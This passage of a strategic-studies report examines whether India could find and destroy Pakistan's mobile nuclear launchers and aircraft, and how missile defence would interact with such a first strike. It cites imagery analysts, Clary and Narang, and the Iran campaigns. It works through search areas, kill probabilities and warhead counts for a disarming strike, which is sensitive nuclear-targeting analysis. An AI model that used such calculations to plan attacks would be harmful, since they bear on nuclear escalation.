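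Claims about nuclear sites went well beyond this evidence. One social media account described Bholari air base as part of Pakistan's nuclear forces. The War Zone's *Claims Swirl As India And Pakistan Assess Results Of Latest Conflict* included an image in which the analyst Damien Symon identified a badly damaged hangar there. The image supports the claim of damage but does not show that the base has a nuclear role, and Kristensen and colleagues do not list Bholari among the bases that may have one.

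At Murid air base, images showed a crater three metres wide, about 30 metres from an entrance to an underground complex. The Hitavada's *Extensive Damages IAF strikes created 3-meter wide crater at Murid air base* (2025) said the strike had damaged the complex, but a crater at that distance from the entrance does not show this. Symon thought the complex might hold special equipment or shelter personnel.

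There were also rumours that India had attacked a nuclear site in the Kirana Hills. Kristensen and colleagues found that local videos suggested at least one explosion but did not appear to show damage to any infrastructure. India denied targeting the site.

Outside analysts checked Pakistan's claims less thoroughly than India's. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*, Christopher Clary found that Pakistan had caused virtually no observable damage to Indian facilities, although India admitted some damage at four installations. But Al Jazeera's *Two wins, two losses* reports that Maxar and Planet released images of damaged Pakistani bases and none of the Indian sites that Pakistan said it had hit. Because few people have seen images of those sites, the lack of observable damage is weaker evidence that Pakistan did little harm.

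### The orders for images of Pahalgam

On 9 May 2025, ThePrint reported that Maxar had received at least 12 orders for images of the Pahalgam area between 2 and 22 February, twice the usual number. There were no orders in March and one on 12 April. Gunmen killed 26 people in the area on 22 April.

ThePrint drew attention to Business Systems International (BSI), a Pakistani company that became a Maxar partner in 2023. Its founder had pleaded guilty in the United States to illegally exporting computer equipment, which went to Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission. According to Firstpost, a 2020 US complaint also alleged that BSI had bought satellite images from a Colorado company and sold them to part of Pakistan's government. But the order data did not include the buyers' names or the images' resolution.

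Maxar denied that BSI was involved. It told ThePrint that BSI had not asked its satellites to photograph the area "this year" and had not bought archived images of it. According to Firstpost, Maxar called reports to the contrary "false and misleading". ThePrint's *Controversial Pakistani firm BSI removed as partner from US satellite company’s website* reports that Maxar removed BSI from its list of partners hours after replying to ThePrint, without explaining why. The denial covers the February orders but does not address who requested new photographs in 2024, when the orders began.

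Ruser saw no abnormal pattern in the orders. A simple calculation supports his doubts. Suppose orders arrive at random, with an average of six every three weeks. There would be 12 or more in about 2 per cent of three-week periods. From June 2024 to April 2025 there were about 16 such periods, so the chance of at least one peak this large would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 28 per cent

The chance would be higher still if some customers ordered several images at once.

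The buyer could have been Indian, since India's defence ministry and space agency are Maxar customers. An intelligence officer told India Today TV that attackers with local helpers would not need new satellite images to shoot tourists at close range. Nobody has publicly shown who placed the orders or whether the attackers saw the images. In parliament, an opposition politician nevertheless accused the government of missing a Pakistani company's request for the images, ThePrint reported.

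### Effects during a crisis

Public images are most useful for correcting false claims if they appear quickly. The May 2025 fighting lasted four days, so a two-week delay like the one Planet first imposed during the Iran war would have kept new pictures from the public until after the fighting ended. A researcher at Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public sources, told GIJN that such delays make early findings less certain. Publishing quickly is also risky, because people can now use AI to alter or invent images. Analysts can reduce this risk by comparing pictures from two companies.

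Quickly delivered images could also reveal Pakistan's launchers as they leave their garrisons. Vantor can deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes. If it photographed a garrison 15 times a day, that would be about three times the rate estimated earlier for India's own satellites. India would still need to know where to look once the launchers had left, and Washington could stop the sale of images. But a public photograph of empty garages might be enough to alarm Indian leaders, who could think Pakistan was preparing to fire when it was only protecting its missiles. Igor Morić, a researcher at Princeton University, warned in Scientific American that too much information about mobile launchers can weaken deterrence.

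Published studies of the garrisons are less dangerous in this respect. India's Cartosat-3 can already photograph the same buildings in similar detail, and the buildings do not move. Militants who want to attack a base may learn more from these studies than India does. A two-week delay would do little harm to this kind of research but would make pictures of moving launchers almost useless to an attacker.

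Images can also make it harder for leaders to back down. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, argue that private satellite images give the public another way to check what governments say, which can affect support for leaders. Writing for Good Authority, they add that leaders have less freedom in handling what the images reveal. In 2019 India could make strong statements about a limited strike, and Ruser thought this helped it satisfy public demands for action without starting a larger war. If pictures had shown within hours that the bombs had missed, voters might have demanded another attack.

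There is little evidence that this has happened between India and Pakistan. In 2019 opposition politicians asked for proof of the damage at Balakot, and Prime Minister Modi accused them of helping India's enemies, but they asked before any high-resolution images of the site were public. India did not bomb the site again after the images appeared. But Pakistan had already retaliated and released a captured Indian pilot before the clearest images became public, so 2019 was not a real test of how such images would affect the first hours of a crisis.

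## Can Pakistan's mobile missiles be found and destroyed?

To disarm Pakistan, India would have to find its longer-range launchers, identify them, hit them and check that none could still fire. It would have to attack nearly all of them at about the same time, because the first explosion would warn the other crews.

### The launchers India would have to find

The table divides Kristensen and Korda's count of 126 land-based launchers by the threat they pose. The likely bases come from Kristensen and colleagues.

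| Missiles | Launchers | Likely peacetime bases | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghauri and Shaheen-II | 48 | Three or four garrisons further inland | Most of India's large cities |
| Shaheen-I and IA | 16 | Near the border, possibly including Gujranwala | Delhi and northern India |
| Babur | 12 | Akro and Pano Aqil | Targets up to 450 km away |
| Nasr, Abdali and Ghaznavi | 50 | Mostly near the border | Troops, bases and towns near the border |

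The 48 Ghauri and Shaheen-II launchers would be the main targets. But a Shaheen-I fired from Gujranwala could reach Delhi, about 500 km away, so protecting the capital as well would mean finding 64 launchers.

Even the figure of 48 is uncertain. According to Kristensen and colleagues, US intelligence said in 2020 only that Pakistan had "fewer than 50" launchers of each type, which would allow for almost twice as many. Pakistan has also added eight launchers, all for the Shaheen-II, since SIPRI counted 118 land-based launchers in January 2021. The Shaheen-II burns solid fuel, while Ghauri crews must load liquid fuel before firing. Kristensen and colleagues think this delay makes the Ghauri more vulnerable to attack.

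In peacetime, each inland garrison would hold an average of 12 to 16 of the 48 launchers, so a surprise attack could destroy many of them with a few weapons. Pakistan stores its warheads separately, so the warheads might survive, but few missiles would be left to carry them. However, missing a single garrison could leave Pakistan with a dozen launchers, and researchers have publicly identified only six of the eight or nine garrisons they suspect exist.

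In a crisis, the 48 launchers could each be in a different place. Clary and Narang suggest that India might leave the battlefield missiles for conventional forces to deal with later. India would still have to tell those missiles apart from the others, and the Ghaznavi and Shaheen-I use similar four-axle launchers.

### From detection to confirmed destruction

An attack on one launcher begins when a sensor detects a vehicle and analysts recognise it as a launcher. They then have to locate it accurately enough for a missile to hit it. India's leaders have to authorise the attack, and staff have to send the position to a missile crew. After the missile lands, India has to use another sensor to check whether it destroyed the launcher.

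India does not publish how long these steps take, so the table uses assumed times. The exceptions are the satellite figures for the first and last steps, which come from the earlier example of the planned fleet. A ballistic missile takes about 7 minutes to fly 700 km.

| Step | Drone already following the launcher | One satellite image |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the launcher and fix its position | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
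| Decide to attack | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Send the position to a missile crew and prepare to fire | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Missile flight | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Total before impact | 25 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Confirm the result | 5 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |

A launcher driving at 40 km/h would travel 28 km in 42 minutes, so an Indian missile aimed at the position in the satellite image would almost certainly miss. The drone's operators could keep correcting the position until the Indian crew fired. The launcher could still drive nearly 5 km during the missile's flight, so the crew might need to redirect the missile in the air. An armed drone overhead could hit the launcher in about a minute, but it would first have to survive Pakistan's air defences.

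Ten minutes is very little time to decide on a nuclear attack. India's leaders could save time by approving the whole operation in advance, but then they would have to rely on staff and software to identify the targets correctly.

Small weaknesses in each step add up. If India had a 98 per cent chance of success at each of five steps, its chance of completing all five against one launcher would be:

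0.98⁵ = 0.90, or 90 per cent

With a 90 per cent chance at each step, it would fall to 59 per cent, and about 20 of 48 launchers would survive.

### How the search area grows

Suppose India loses track of a launcher that can drive at 40 km/h. After 30 minutes it could be anywhere within 20 km of its last known position, an area of about 1,260 square km. The area grows with the square of the time, so doubling the time makes it four times as large.

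| Time unseen | Greatest distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 square km |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 square km |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,030 square km |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,100 square km |

In the earlier example, India's planned satellites would pass over about once an hour on average, so on each pass India would have to search about 5,000 square km for each launcher that had kept moving.

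Nuclear weapons would not solve this problem, even though they do not need a precise position. If each explosion disabled any launcher within 2 km, it would cover about 12.6 square km, and India would need at least 100 warheads to cover the area one launcher could reach in half an hour.

Roads and terrain greatly narrow the search, because a heavy launcher moves more easily on roads than across canals, steep hills or soft ground. If only four roads led away from its last position, India would have to search 80 km of road instead of 1,260 square km of country. One explosion would cover about 4 km of road, so covering all four roads would still take 20 warheads for one launcher. But India could search the roads with drones first, and Clary and Narang suggest that it might also have spies or hidden ground sensors at important places. Roads would narrow the search much less on the plains of Punjab,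 where they branch every few kilometres, than in the mountains of Balochistan.

### Why destroying 90 per cent is not enough

Suppose Pakistan has 50 longer-range launchers and India has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent of one another, an average of five launchers survive. The chance of destroying them all is:

0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

India would need a 98.6 per cent chance of destroying each launcher to have an even chance of destroying all 50, because 0.986⁵⁰ is about 0.5.

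| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survive | Chance that no more than two survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 54% |
| 98.6% | 0.7 | About 50% | 97% |
| 99.8% | 0.1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The last column matters if India believes its missile defences could stop one or two missiles.

The size of the force also matters. If India had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 64 launchers, an average of 6.4 would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would fall to 0.1 per cent. Even if India somehow destroyed every Ghauri before its crew could fire, an average of 2.4 of the 24 Shaheen-II launchers would survive, and the chance of destroying all 24 would be 8 per cent.

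India could aim two weapons at each launcher. If each weapon had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, the pair would have a 99 per cent chance, and the chance of destroying all 50 launchers would rise to 61 per cent. The second weapon helps if the main risk is a missile malfunction, but not if the launcher has already left, because both weapons would then hit an empty site.

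Many likely errors would affect several launchers at once. Cloud could hide a whole district from cameras. Pakistan might have a type of decoy that fools India's software everywhere, or a garrison that India does not know about. At Balakot in 2019, a single mistake in the target data may have made India's bombs miss.

Shared errors can make complete success more likely as well as less likely. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that India's intelligence is sound, in which case it destroys 98 per cent of the launchers. There is a 10 per cent chance of a serious shared error, in which case it destroys only 18 per cent. The average success rate is still 90 per cent:

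0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90

| Outcome for 50 launchers | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none survive | 0.5% | 33% |
| Chance that 20 or more survive | Almost zero | 10% |

The 0.5 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of India's chances. In the second case, an Indian leader would have one chance in three of disarming Pakistan completely, but also one chance in ten of facing about 41 launchers. Military planners could not easily tell which case they were in, because exercises against Indian vehicles would not reveal a mistake about Pakistani ones.

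### Decoys and the 1991 hunt for Scuds

The best-known failure to find mobile missiles was in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles from trucks. According to Clary and Narang, the United States and its allies carried out nearly 1,500 air strikes against the launchers and probably did not destroy any. Aircrews thought they had destroyed about 80, but they had probably hit decoys and ordinary vehicles, such as fuel tankers, that looked like launchers to pilots or on sensors.

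The coalition forces hunting for Iraqi missile launchers had good equipment for the time, including U-2 spy planes with radar and many satellites. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reports that special forces also searched on the ground, while the Iraqis hid launchers under bridges by day and fired at night. A US Air Force survey after the war found that the coalition had not identified the launch sites and hiding places before the bombing started.

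India would be better prepared in this respect than the US-led coalition was in 1991. Clary and Narang think India has probably treated the locations of Pakistan's launch sites as a high intelligence priority for decades. India also has drones that can watch a road for many hours, which the coalition lacked. But they consider the gap between India's surveillance today and America's in 1991 "not enormous".

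The 80 false successes are at least as worrying as the missed launchers. The coalition's mistake was not catastrophic because Iraq's Scuds carried conventional warheads. An Indian government that received a similar report might send its army into Pakistan, believing that Pakistan could no longer retaliate.

Decoys are a cheap way to cause such mistakes. Clary and Narang quote a 2001 RAND study that called a launcher "little more than a dressed-up tractor-trailer rig". Suppose Pakistan had three good decoys for each of its 48 Ghauri and Shaheen-II launchers, or 192 vehicles in all. If India had 100 weapons available and could not tell the vehicles apart, it would aim at an average of 25 real launchers:

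48 × 100 ÷ 192 = 25

The other 23 would survive even if every weapon hit its target. Decoys are less useful against a drone that has followed a real launcher from its garage, because the drone's operators know where the vehicle came from. Decoys are most useful after the drone has lost sight of the launcher.

### Israel and the United States against Iran

Recent campaigns against Iran have been much more successful than the Scud hunt. CEPA, a US think tank, describes Israel's June 2025 campaign as arguably the first to destroy mobile launchers from the air on a large scale. Israel eliminated about half of Iran's estimated 400 mobile launchers in that 12-day war, according to Hvylya's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article by the analysts Nicole Grajewski and Ankit Panda. Iran still fired roughly 500 missiles.

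According to CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*, Israel gained control of the air over Iran in less than four days, while Russia had failed to gain it over Ukraine in more than three years. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) argues that Iran's weak air defences undermined its plan to protect missiles in underground bases. Israeli aircraft could attack launchers as they came out and block the tunnel entrances to trap the rest.

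The United States and Israel began a longer campaign in 2026. Iran spread its launchers around the country and hid them in barns, thickets and under bridges, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026). A launcher that left its hiding place could come under attack within minutes. Ynetnews reported that drones did much of the detection and targeting, and that some carried small missiles that could disable a launcher. Arming the drones removes most of the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it.

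The results of the strikes on Iran's launchers are much less clear than the videos of burning launchers suggest. According to CEPA, the Israeli Air Force said it had destroyed more than 300 launchers. But The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported in mid-March that the estimated number of surviving launchers had hardly changed during a week of intensive attacks. The first strikes probably hit the launchers that were easiest to find. *Race to the Bottom*, an analysis in the newsletter Missile Matters, similarly attributes much of the success to prewar Israeli and US intelligence on where Iran stored its launchers.

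Later estimates varied widely. Israel said in March that it had destroyed or disabled about 60 per cent of 470 Iranian launchers, according to *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran’s missile launchers still intact* in The Times of Israel. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN in April that US intelligence thought about half were still intact after five weeks. Ynetnews' *US intelligence* gave an Israeli estimate of about 25 per cent intact. In May, US intelligence put the intact share at about 70 per cent, according to Ynetnews. The last column of the table applies each share to Pakistan's 48 longer-range launchers.

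| Estimate for Iran in 2026 | Share of launchers remaining | Equivalent for Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, March | About 40% | 19 launchers |
| US intelligence, early April | About 50%, possibly including buried launchers | 24 launchers |
| Israeli officials, early April | About 25%, excluding buried launchers | 12 launchers |
| US intelligence, early May | About 70% | 34 launchers |

According to the essay *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a CIA assessment put the figure even higher, at about 75 per cent. The essay compares the campaign with the Scud hunt and with Allied attacks on German missile sites in the Second World War.

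Part of the disagreement is about how to classify a launcher that is intact but cannot fire until someone digs it out from behind a collapsed tunnel entrance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that Iran had regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities.

Public claims were even further from the intelligence. In June, two days after Kuwait said it had intercepted 30 ballistic missiles, President Trump said Iran had 21 or 22 per cent of its missiles left (AFP, *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*). In November, Ben Ari (2026) reported in Hebrew for Ynet that the United States thought Iran still had at least half its pre-war stock. The attackers therefore disagreed for months about what they had destroyed, even though they could fly over Iran and photograph the damage, whereas India would need to know within minutes what it had destroyed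 in Pakistan.

Several differences would make Pakistan a harder target than Iran:

- Air defences. Pakistan's are much stronger than those Iran had left when Israel's armed drones hunted its launchers.
- Practice. Grajewski and Panda argue that Iran's earlier missile attacks gave its enemies useful training. Pakistan has never fired its longer-range missiles in a war, so India has had no similar chance to study how the crews operate.
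- The cost of a late success. If Israel destroyed a launcher just after it had fired, the launcher could not fire again. A Pakistani crew with a nuclear missile would only need to fire once.
- The meaning of success. Trapping conventional missiles underground for a few weeks reduces the damage they do. Trapping nuclear missiles would help India only if it could keep them trapped until the war ended.

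Other differences would help India. It would have to find 48 longer-range launchers, compared with 470 in Iran, and Pakistan is about half Iran's size. India could also use nuclear weapons, which would do far more damage to tunnels and could destroy launchers whose positions it knew only roughly. But if 25 per cent of the launchers survived, the lowest estimate for Iran, Pakistan would still have 12 after five weeks of bombing, and India would need to destroy a much larger share in its first hour.

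### Lieber and Press against the sceptics

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are the best-known advocates of the view that mobile missiles are becoming easier to destroy. States have long protected their nuclear weapons by hiding them or putting them in strong shelters. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that better sensors have made hiding less effective and more accurate weapons have made shelters less effective. Clary and Narang think India's interest in counterforce may be evidence that this change has reached regional powers as well as the United States.

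Lieber and Press illustrated the argument by calculating how well radar satellites could watch the roads that North Korea's mobile missiles would use. A rough version of the calculation for Pakistan is less favourable to the attacker. Suppose a launcher drives for 20 minutes from one tunnel to another, and satellites pass at random times. With India's present fleet, which makes about five passes a day in the earlier example, the chance that at least one satellite passes during the drive is about 7 per cent. With the planned fleet's 23 passes, it is 28 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, India would need about 166 passes a day, seven times the planned number. To detect the launcher, a satellite would also have to be imaging the right road as it passed.

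Drones are a much better way to close these gaps, but they are easier to use around North Korea than around Pakistan. North Korea has the sea on two sides, so American aircraft can observe it from both. Pakistan has more than six times the area, and much of it is beyond the range of radar aircraft that stay over India. The United States also has far more satellites than India. So even if Lieber and Press are right about America's chances against North Korea, India may not have similar chances against Pakistan.

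Sceptics accept that modern weapons can hit a known position, but they doubt that an attacker will know where a well-prepared enemy has hidden its missiles. James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, thinks finding them is still extremely difficult.

The volume of satellite data used to be another obstacle. Inside Science listed it among several problems in finding North Korean missiles. Better AI has made it less of a problem. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought machine learning could help states find and track mobile launchers, but stressed that a disarming strike needs this information in real time.

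The defender can also adapt. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the methods of finding them as evolving together. Lieber himself told Inside Science that North Korea would develop countermeasures to any technology the United States introduced. Such adaptation weakens any forecast based only on better sensors. If India buys more radar satellites, Pakistan can build more decoys or drive its launchers less often.

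The Iranian campaigns support Lieber and Press on one point, because mobile launchers proved far more vulnerable than in 1991, but they also support the sceptics, because many launchers survived. Which result matters more depends on the attacker's aim. Destroying half of an enemy's conventional launchers is a major military success, but a disarming strike that destroyed half of Pakistan's nuclear launchers would leave about 24.

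### Aircraft, tunnels and the number of warheads

India would also have to attack Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft. Kristensen and Korda count 36 Mirages, which in peacetime are at two air bases, Masroor and Rafiqui. Attacking each base with two warheads would take four. In a crisis, crews could disperse the aircraft among the 78 airfields counted earlier. Attacking all of these would take 89 warheads, and Clary and Narang conclude that India might need nearly 100. To avoid attacking every airfield, India would have to know where almost all of Pakistan's aircraft are. Clary and Narang count more than 100 that could carry nuclear weapons, because they include types such as the F-16, whose nuclear role is now uncertain.

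Pakistan's air force has practised such dispersal for decades, and it moved combat aircraft during a period of tension as recently as 2017.

Large air bases are also difficult targets. Clary and Narang used NUKEMAP, an online tool that estimates the effects of nuclear explosions, to compare two attacks on Mushaf air base at Sargodha. A 10-kiloton weapon at the centre might kill fewer than 35,000 people, but aircraft parked at the edge could survive. A weapon large enough to destroy those aircraft would kill nearly 400,000. India could instead set off a smaller weapon near the ground to crater the runway, but this would produce radioactive fallout. At bases closer to the border, much of the fallout could land in India.

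Underground sites could use up even more warheads. Some appear large enough for dozens of launchers, so one successful attack could be very valuable. But India might not know whether a site was full or empty, or how its tunnels were connected, so it might have to attack every entrance. Clary and Narang call such a site a potential "warhead sponge". Kristensen and colleagues count at least 10 entrances at Sargodha alone.

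A rough total for a crisis, with the aircraft and launchers already dispersed, would be:

| Targets | Warheads |
|---|---|
| 78 airfields | 89 |
| 48 longer-range launchers, two warheads each | 96 |
| 10 tunnel entrances at Sargodha, one warhead each | 10 |
| Total | 195 |

India has about 190 nuclear warheads. The estimate of how many a strike would require assumes that India knows where every launcher is. Conventional missiles could replace some of the nuclear warheads, especially against runways and tunnel entrances, but would be poorly suited to launchers whose positions were uncertain.

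An attack without warning would need far fewer warheads. Four for the two Mirage bases and four for each of nine missile garrisons would make 40. India has enough suitable missiles for that. But it would have to start a nuclear war when it had little reason to expect a Pakistani attack, and be sure that no launchers were away on exercises.

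## Missile defence against the warheads that survive

If India destroyed 90 per cent of Pakistan's 50 or so longer-range launchers, about five would be left. India's current and planned defences could not reliably stop 50 warheads, but they might stop most of five. India would then not need to find every launcher. Clary and Narang suggest that stopping the few warheads that survive an Indian first strike could be the main purpose of India's missile defences, even though the equipment is defensive.

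### The combined effect of a strike and a defence

Suppose India has an 80 per cent chance of intercepting each warhead. If Pakistan fired 50 missiles with one warhead each, an average of 10 warheads would get through. If India had first attacked the launchers with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the calculation would be:

Chance that a launcher survives and its warhead gets through: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

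Average number of warheads that get through: 50 × 0.02 = 1

Chance that none gets through: 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, or 36 per cent

There would also be a 37 per cent chance that exactly one warhead got through and a 26 per cent chance that two or more did. For other assumptions, the table gives the chance that none gets through.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | No defence | 50% interception | 80% interception | 95% interception |
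|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 0% | Almost 0% | 0.001% | 8% |
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.5% | 13% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 8% | 36% | 78% |
| 95% | 8% | 28% | 61% | 88% |

Against 50 warheads, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, combined with a defence that has an 80 per cent chance of intercepting each surviving warhead, gives India a better than one in three chance of escaping without a nuclear explosion. Either measure alone would almost certainly let at least one warhead through. Adding the defence has the same effect as raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 90 to 98 per cent.

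Shared errors make a disarming strike both more tempting and more dangerous. In the earlier example, there was a 10 per cent chance of a serious mistake that left about 41 launchers intact. With a defence that intercepts 80 per cent of warheads, the chance that none gets through rises to 74 per cent. But if India made the mistake, about eight warheads would get through, and more if it ran out of interceptors.

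The calculation assumes that each surviving crew fires a working missile. Some missiles would fail, which would help India. India would also benefit from choosing the time of the attack, because it could have its radars on and its interceptor crews ready.

A more doubtful assumption is that every missile flies towards a defended city. India has dozens of cities with more than a million people. If the surviving Pakistani crews knew that Delhi and Mumbai had interceptors, they could aim at Jaipur or Ahmedabad instead.

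### India's two-layer programme

India began its ballistic missile defence programme in 1999, according to Mandal's *India conducts maiden flight test of NASM-MR anti-ship missile*. The system has two layers. One interceptor tries to hit the warhead in space or the upper atmosphere, and if it misses, another tries lower down.

India's state missile developer, DRDO, built two interceptors for the first phase of the country's missile defence programme: the Prithvi Air Defence interceptor for high altitudes and the Advanced Air Defence interceptor for lower ones. The Tribune's *India successfully tests multi-layered air defence against ballistic missiles* dates the first test to 2006–07. DRDO later said it was ready to protect two cities, but Clary and Narang noted in 2019 that the government had not decided to deploy the system. India has still not disclosed the system's full operational capabilities.

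The second phase uses two newer interceptors, the AD-1 and AD-2, against missiles with ranges of up to 5,000 km. That range suits China's missiles better than Pakistan's, since Pakistan's longest-range missile in service flies 2,000 km. But interceptors that can stop a warhead from a 5,000 km missile should also be able to stop one from a 2,000 km missile, because it arrives more slowly, at about 4 km per second compared with roughly 6.

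DRDO tested the system on 10 and 11 June 2026. The defence ministry said that the interceptors "successfully engaged their respective targets" and that India could now engage missiles up to intercontinental range. However, Pasricha notes in *India touts new ballistic missile defense prowess after tests* (2026) that the ministry did not give the targets' range. An intercontinental missile is usually defined as one that flies more than 5,500 km, so the claim goes beyond the system's stated design. The number of interceptors flown is also unclear. The Tribune reports three interceptor trials, while Pasricha's account suggests that one of the three flights tested an anti-ship missile.

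Ajey Lele, an analyst at a defence institute in New Delhi, told Pasricha that it "remains to be seen" when India can put the systems into operation.

### The S-400 and Sudarshan Chakra

India also signed a $5.4 billion contract with Russia in 2018 for five S-400 air defence systems. Russia had delivered three by 2023, but its war in Ukraine delayed the other two (The Moscow Times, 2026). The fourth arrived in May–June 2026, and Hindustan Times' *India could get its fifth S-400 system from Russia early next year* (2026) says the fifth could arrive in early 2027. The Week's *When will India receive fourth and fifth S-400 missile systems from Russia?* (2026) places two of the first three near Pakistan and one in Sikkim, near China.

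In August 2025 Prime Minister Modi announced a much larger plan, Mission Sudarshan Chakra, to protect the country from aircraft, drones and missiles by 2035. India also calls the S-400 Sudarshan Chakra, which can make news reports confusing. Jagran's *S-400, कुशा और आकाश*, published in Hindi on 30 November 2026, describes the mission as a network, still in preparation, that will link the S-400 to Indian-made systems.

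India's DRDO is developing Kusha, a long-range anti-aircraft missile system. Its first test, in July 2026, used an electronically simulated target rather than a real missile (Rana, 2026, *India conducts maiden flight test of Kusha long-range air defence missile*). Kusha will have three interceptors, with ranges of about 150, 250 and 400 km, and DRDO has yet to test the two with the longest ranges.

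| System | Intended targets | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase interceptors | Short- and medium-range ballistic missiles | Tested; extent of deployment not public |
| AD-1 and AD-2 | Ballistic missiles with ranges up to 5,000 km | In testing; no public date for service |
| S-400 | Aircraft, cruise missiles and some ballistic missiles | Four of five delivered; Russia has submitted a proposal for five more |
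| Kusha | Aircraft, drones and missiles | First test in July 2026; first units expected around 2028 |
| Sudarshan Chakra | All of these, through one network | In development; target date 2035 |

India could therefore have a much better defence in the mid-2030s than it has now. If it attempted a disarming strike in 2026, it would depend mainly on the S-400 and whatever it has deployed from the first phase.

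### Aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles

The S-400 can hit aircraft up to 380 km away, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Its advertised range against ballistic missiles is only about 60 km, because a warhead falls steeply and very fast. A 380 km radius covers about 40 times the area of a 60 km radius. One S-400 battery near Delhi might help protect the capital from a Shaheen-II, but it could not protect all of northern India.

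Clary and Narang cite a study in which the S-400 was reportedly capable of intercepting any ballistic missile in Pakistan's strategic force at the time. But it might not do so reliably, and India may not have enough batteries in the right places. Five systems with two batteries each could protect at most 10 separate areas, including any that India wants to defend against China.

A low-flying cruise missile is much slower than a ballistic one, but the curve of the Earth hides it. If a radar antenna is 20 metres above flat ground and the missile is flying at 50 metres, the distance at which the radar can first see it is roughly:

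4.12 × (√20 + √50) = 48 km

At 800 km/h, the missile would cover that distance in less than four minutes. A radar aircraft flying at 9 km could in principle detect it from more than 400 km away, but India has only six and could not keep them all in the air. Pakistan's 12 Babur cruise missile launchers are not among the 50 in the calculation above, but a Babur fired from south-eastern Sindh could reach Ahmedabad.

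The fighting of May 2025 is weak evidence of how well India could defend against nuclear missiles. Pakistan did not fire any Ghauri or Shaheen missiles, so India has never had to intercept one in war. The S-400's best-known success was against a Pakistani surveillance aircraft, which India says it shot down from about 300 km away, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Air Defence Gets Stronger As Fourth S-400 Squadron Arrives From Russia*. India also had success against drones, but drones and large, slow aircraft are very different targets from a warhead falling at 4 km per second.

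### The claim of a 99.8 per cent kill probability

DRDO has said that its two-layer system has a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying an incoming missile. Clary and Narang trace the figure to a March 2009 news report and write that it "strains mathematical credulity".

The arithmetic is possible. If each of two interceptors has a 95.5 per cent chance of success, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

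1 − 0.045² = 0.998, or 99.8 per cent

But 95.5 per cent is a very high success rate for a single interceptor, and DRDO could not have demonstrated it by 2009. DRDO would have needed about 65 successful tests in a row to be 95 per cent confident of a rate that high, and it had carried out its first test only two or three years earlier.

The assumption of independence is even harder to justify. Both interceptors might rely on the same radar, the same software and the same prediction of the warhead's path. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a fault or deception that defeated both, the combined success rate would be:

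0.95 × 0.998 = 0.948, or about 95 per cent

The chance of failure would rise 26-fold, from 0.2 per cent to 5.2 per cent. A third interceptor that depended on the same radar would barely reduce that chance.

Interception also tends to be easier in tests than in war, because DRDO knows roughly when a test target will fly and where it will come from. Pakistan would give no such notice and could try to deceive the radar.

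### Decoys, salvos and short flight times

Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. Wright (2026) concludes in *Space-based Missile Defense* that the problem of telling the two apart is still unsolved after decades of work. Wright was writing about American defences against long-range missiles, which spend much longer in space than Pakistan's do.

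A missile on a normal path of 2,000 km would spend about 10 minutes above 100 km, long enough for decoys to be useful. One flying the 500 km from Gujranwala to Delhi would spend only about two minutes there. Decoys would help Pakistan less on the shorter flight, but India would also have very little time to use its high-altitude interceptors.

India's lower layer can largely avoid the problem of decoys because air slows light decoys more than warheads. But a warhead from a missile with a 2,000 km range would reach the ground about 40 seconds after falling below an altitude of 100 km. The lower interceptors would have to identify and hit it in that time, and might not have time for a second attempt.

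A missile fired from Gujranwala would reach Delhi in about six minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for a 2,000 km flight. India's defences would therefore have less time to protect the capital than more distant targets.

Pakistan could also fire a salvo, meaning many missiles at nearly the same time. An S-400 battery can deal with only a limited number of targets at once. Each S-400 system has 128 missiles, far more than the five survivors, but some of those missiles are for aircraft.

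Suppose the defences around Delhi could engage four warheads at once, with an 80 per cent chance of stopping each, and Pakistan fired five nuclear missiles and 10 conventional ones. If India could not tell them apart, it would on average engage 1.3 nuclear warheads and stop about one, so about four would get through.

A disarming strike would make such a salvo harder to organise. The surviving crews might be hundreds of kilometres apart and unable to contact one another, so they might fire one at a time. This is another reason a defence that Pakistan could easily overwhelm in peacetime might work better after a strike.

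### Ababeel and the problem of putting several warheads on one missile

Pakistan's most direct response to India's defences is the Ababeel, a multiple-warhead missile it is developing. After the first test, in January 2017, Pakistan's military said the Ababeel was meant to ensure that Pakistan's missiles could survive as missile defences grew in the region. Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, writes in *Stability under Pressure* (2026) that the purpose is to "deny India confidence" that its defences could neutralise Pakistan's retaliation.

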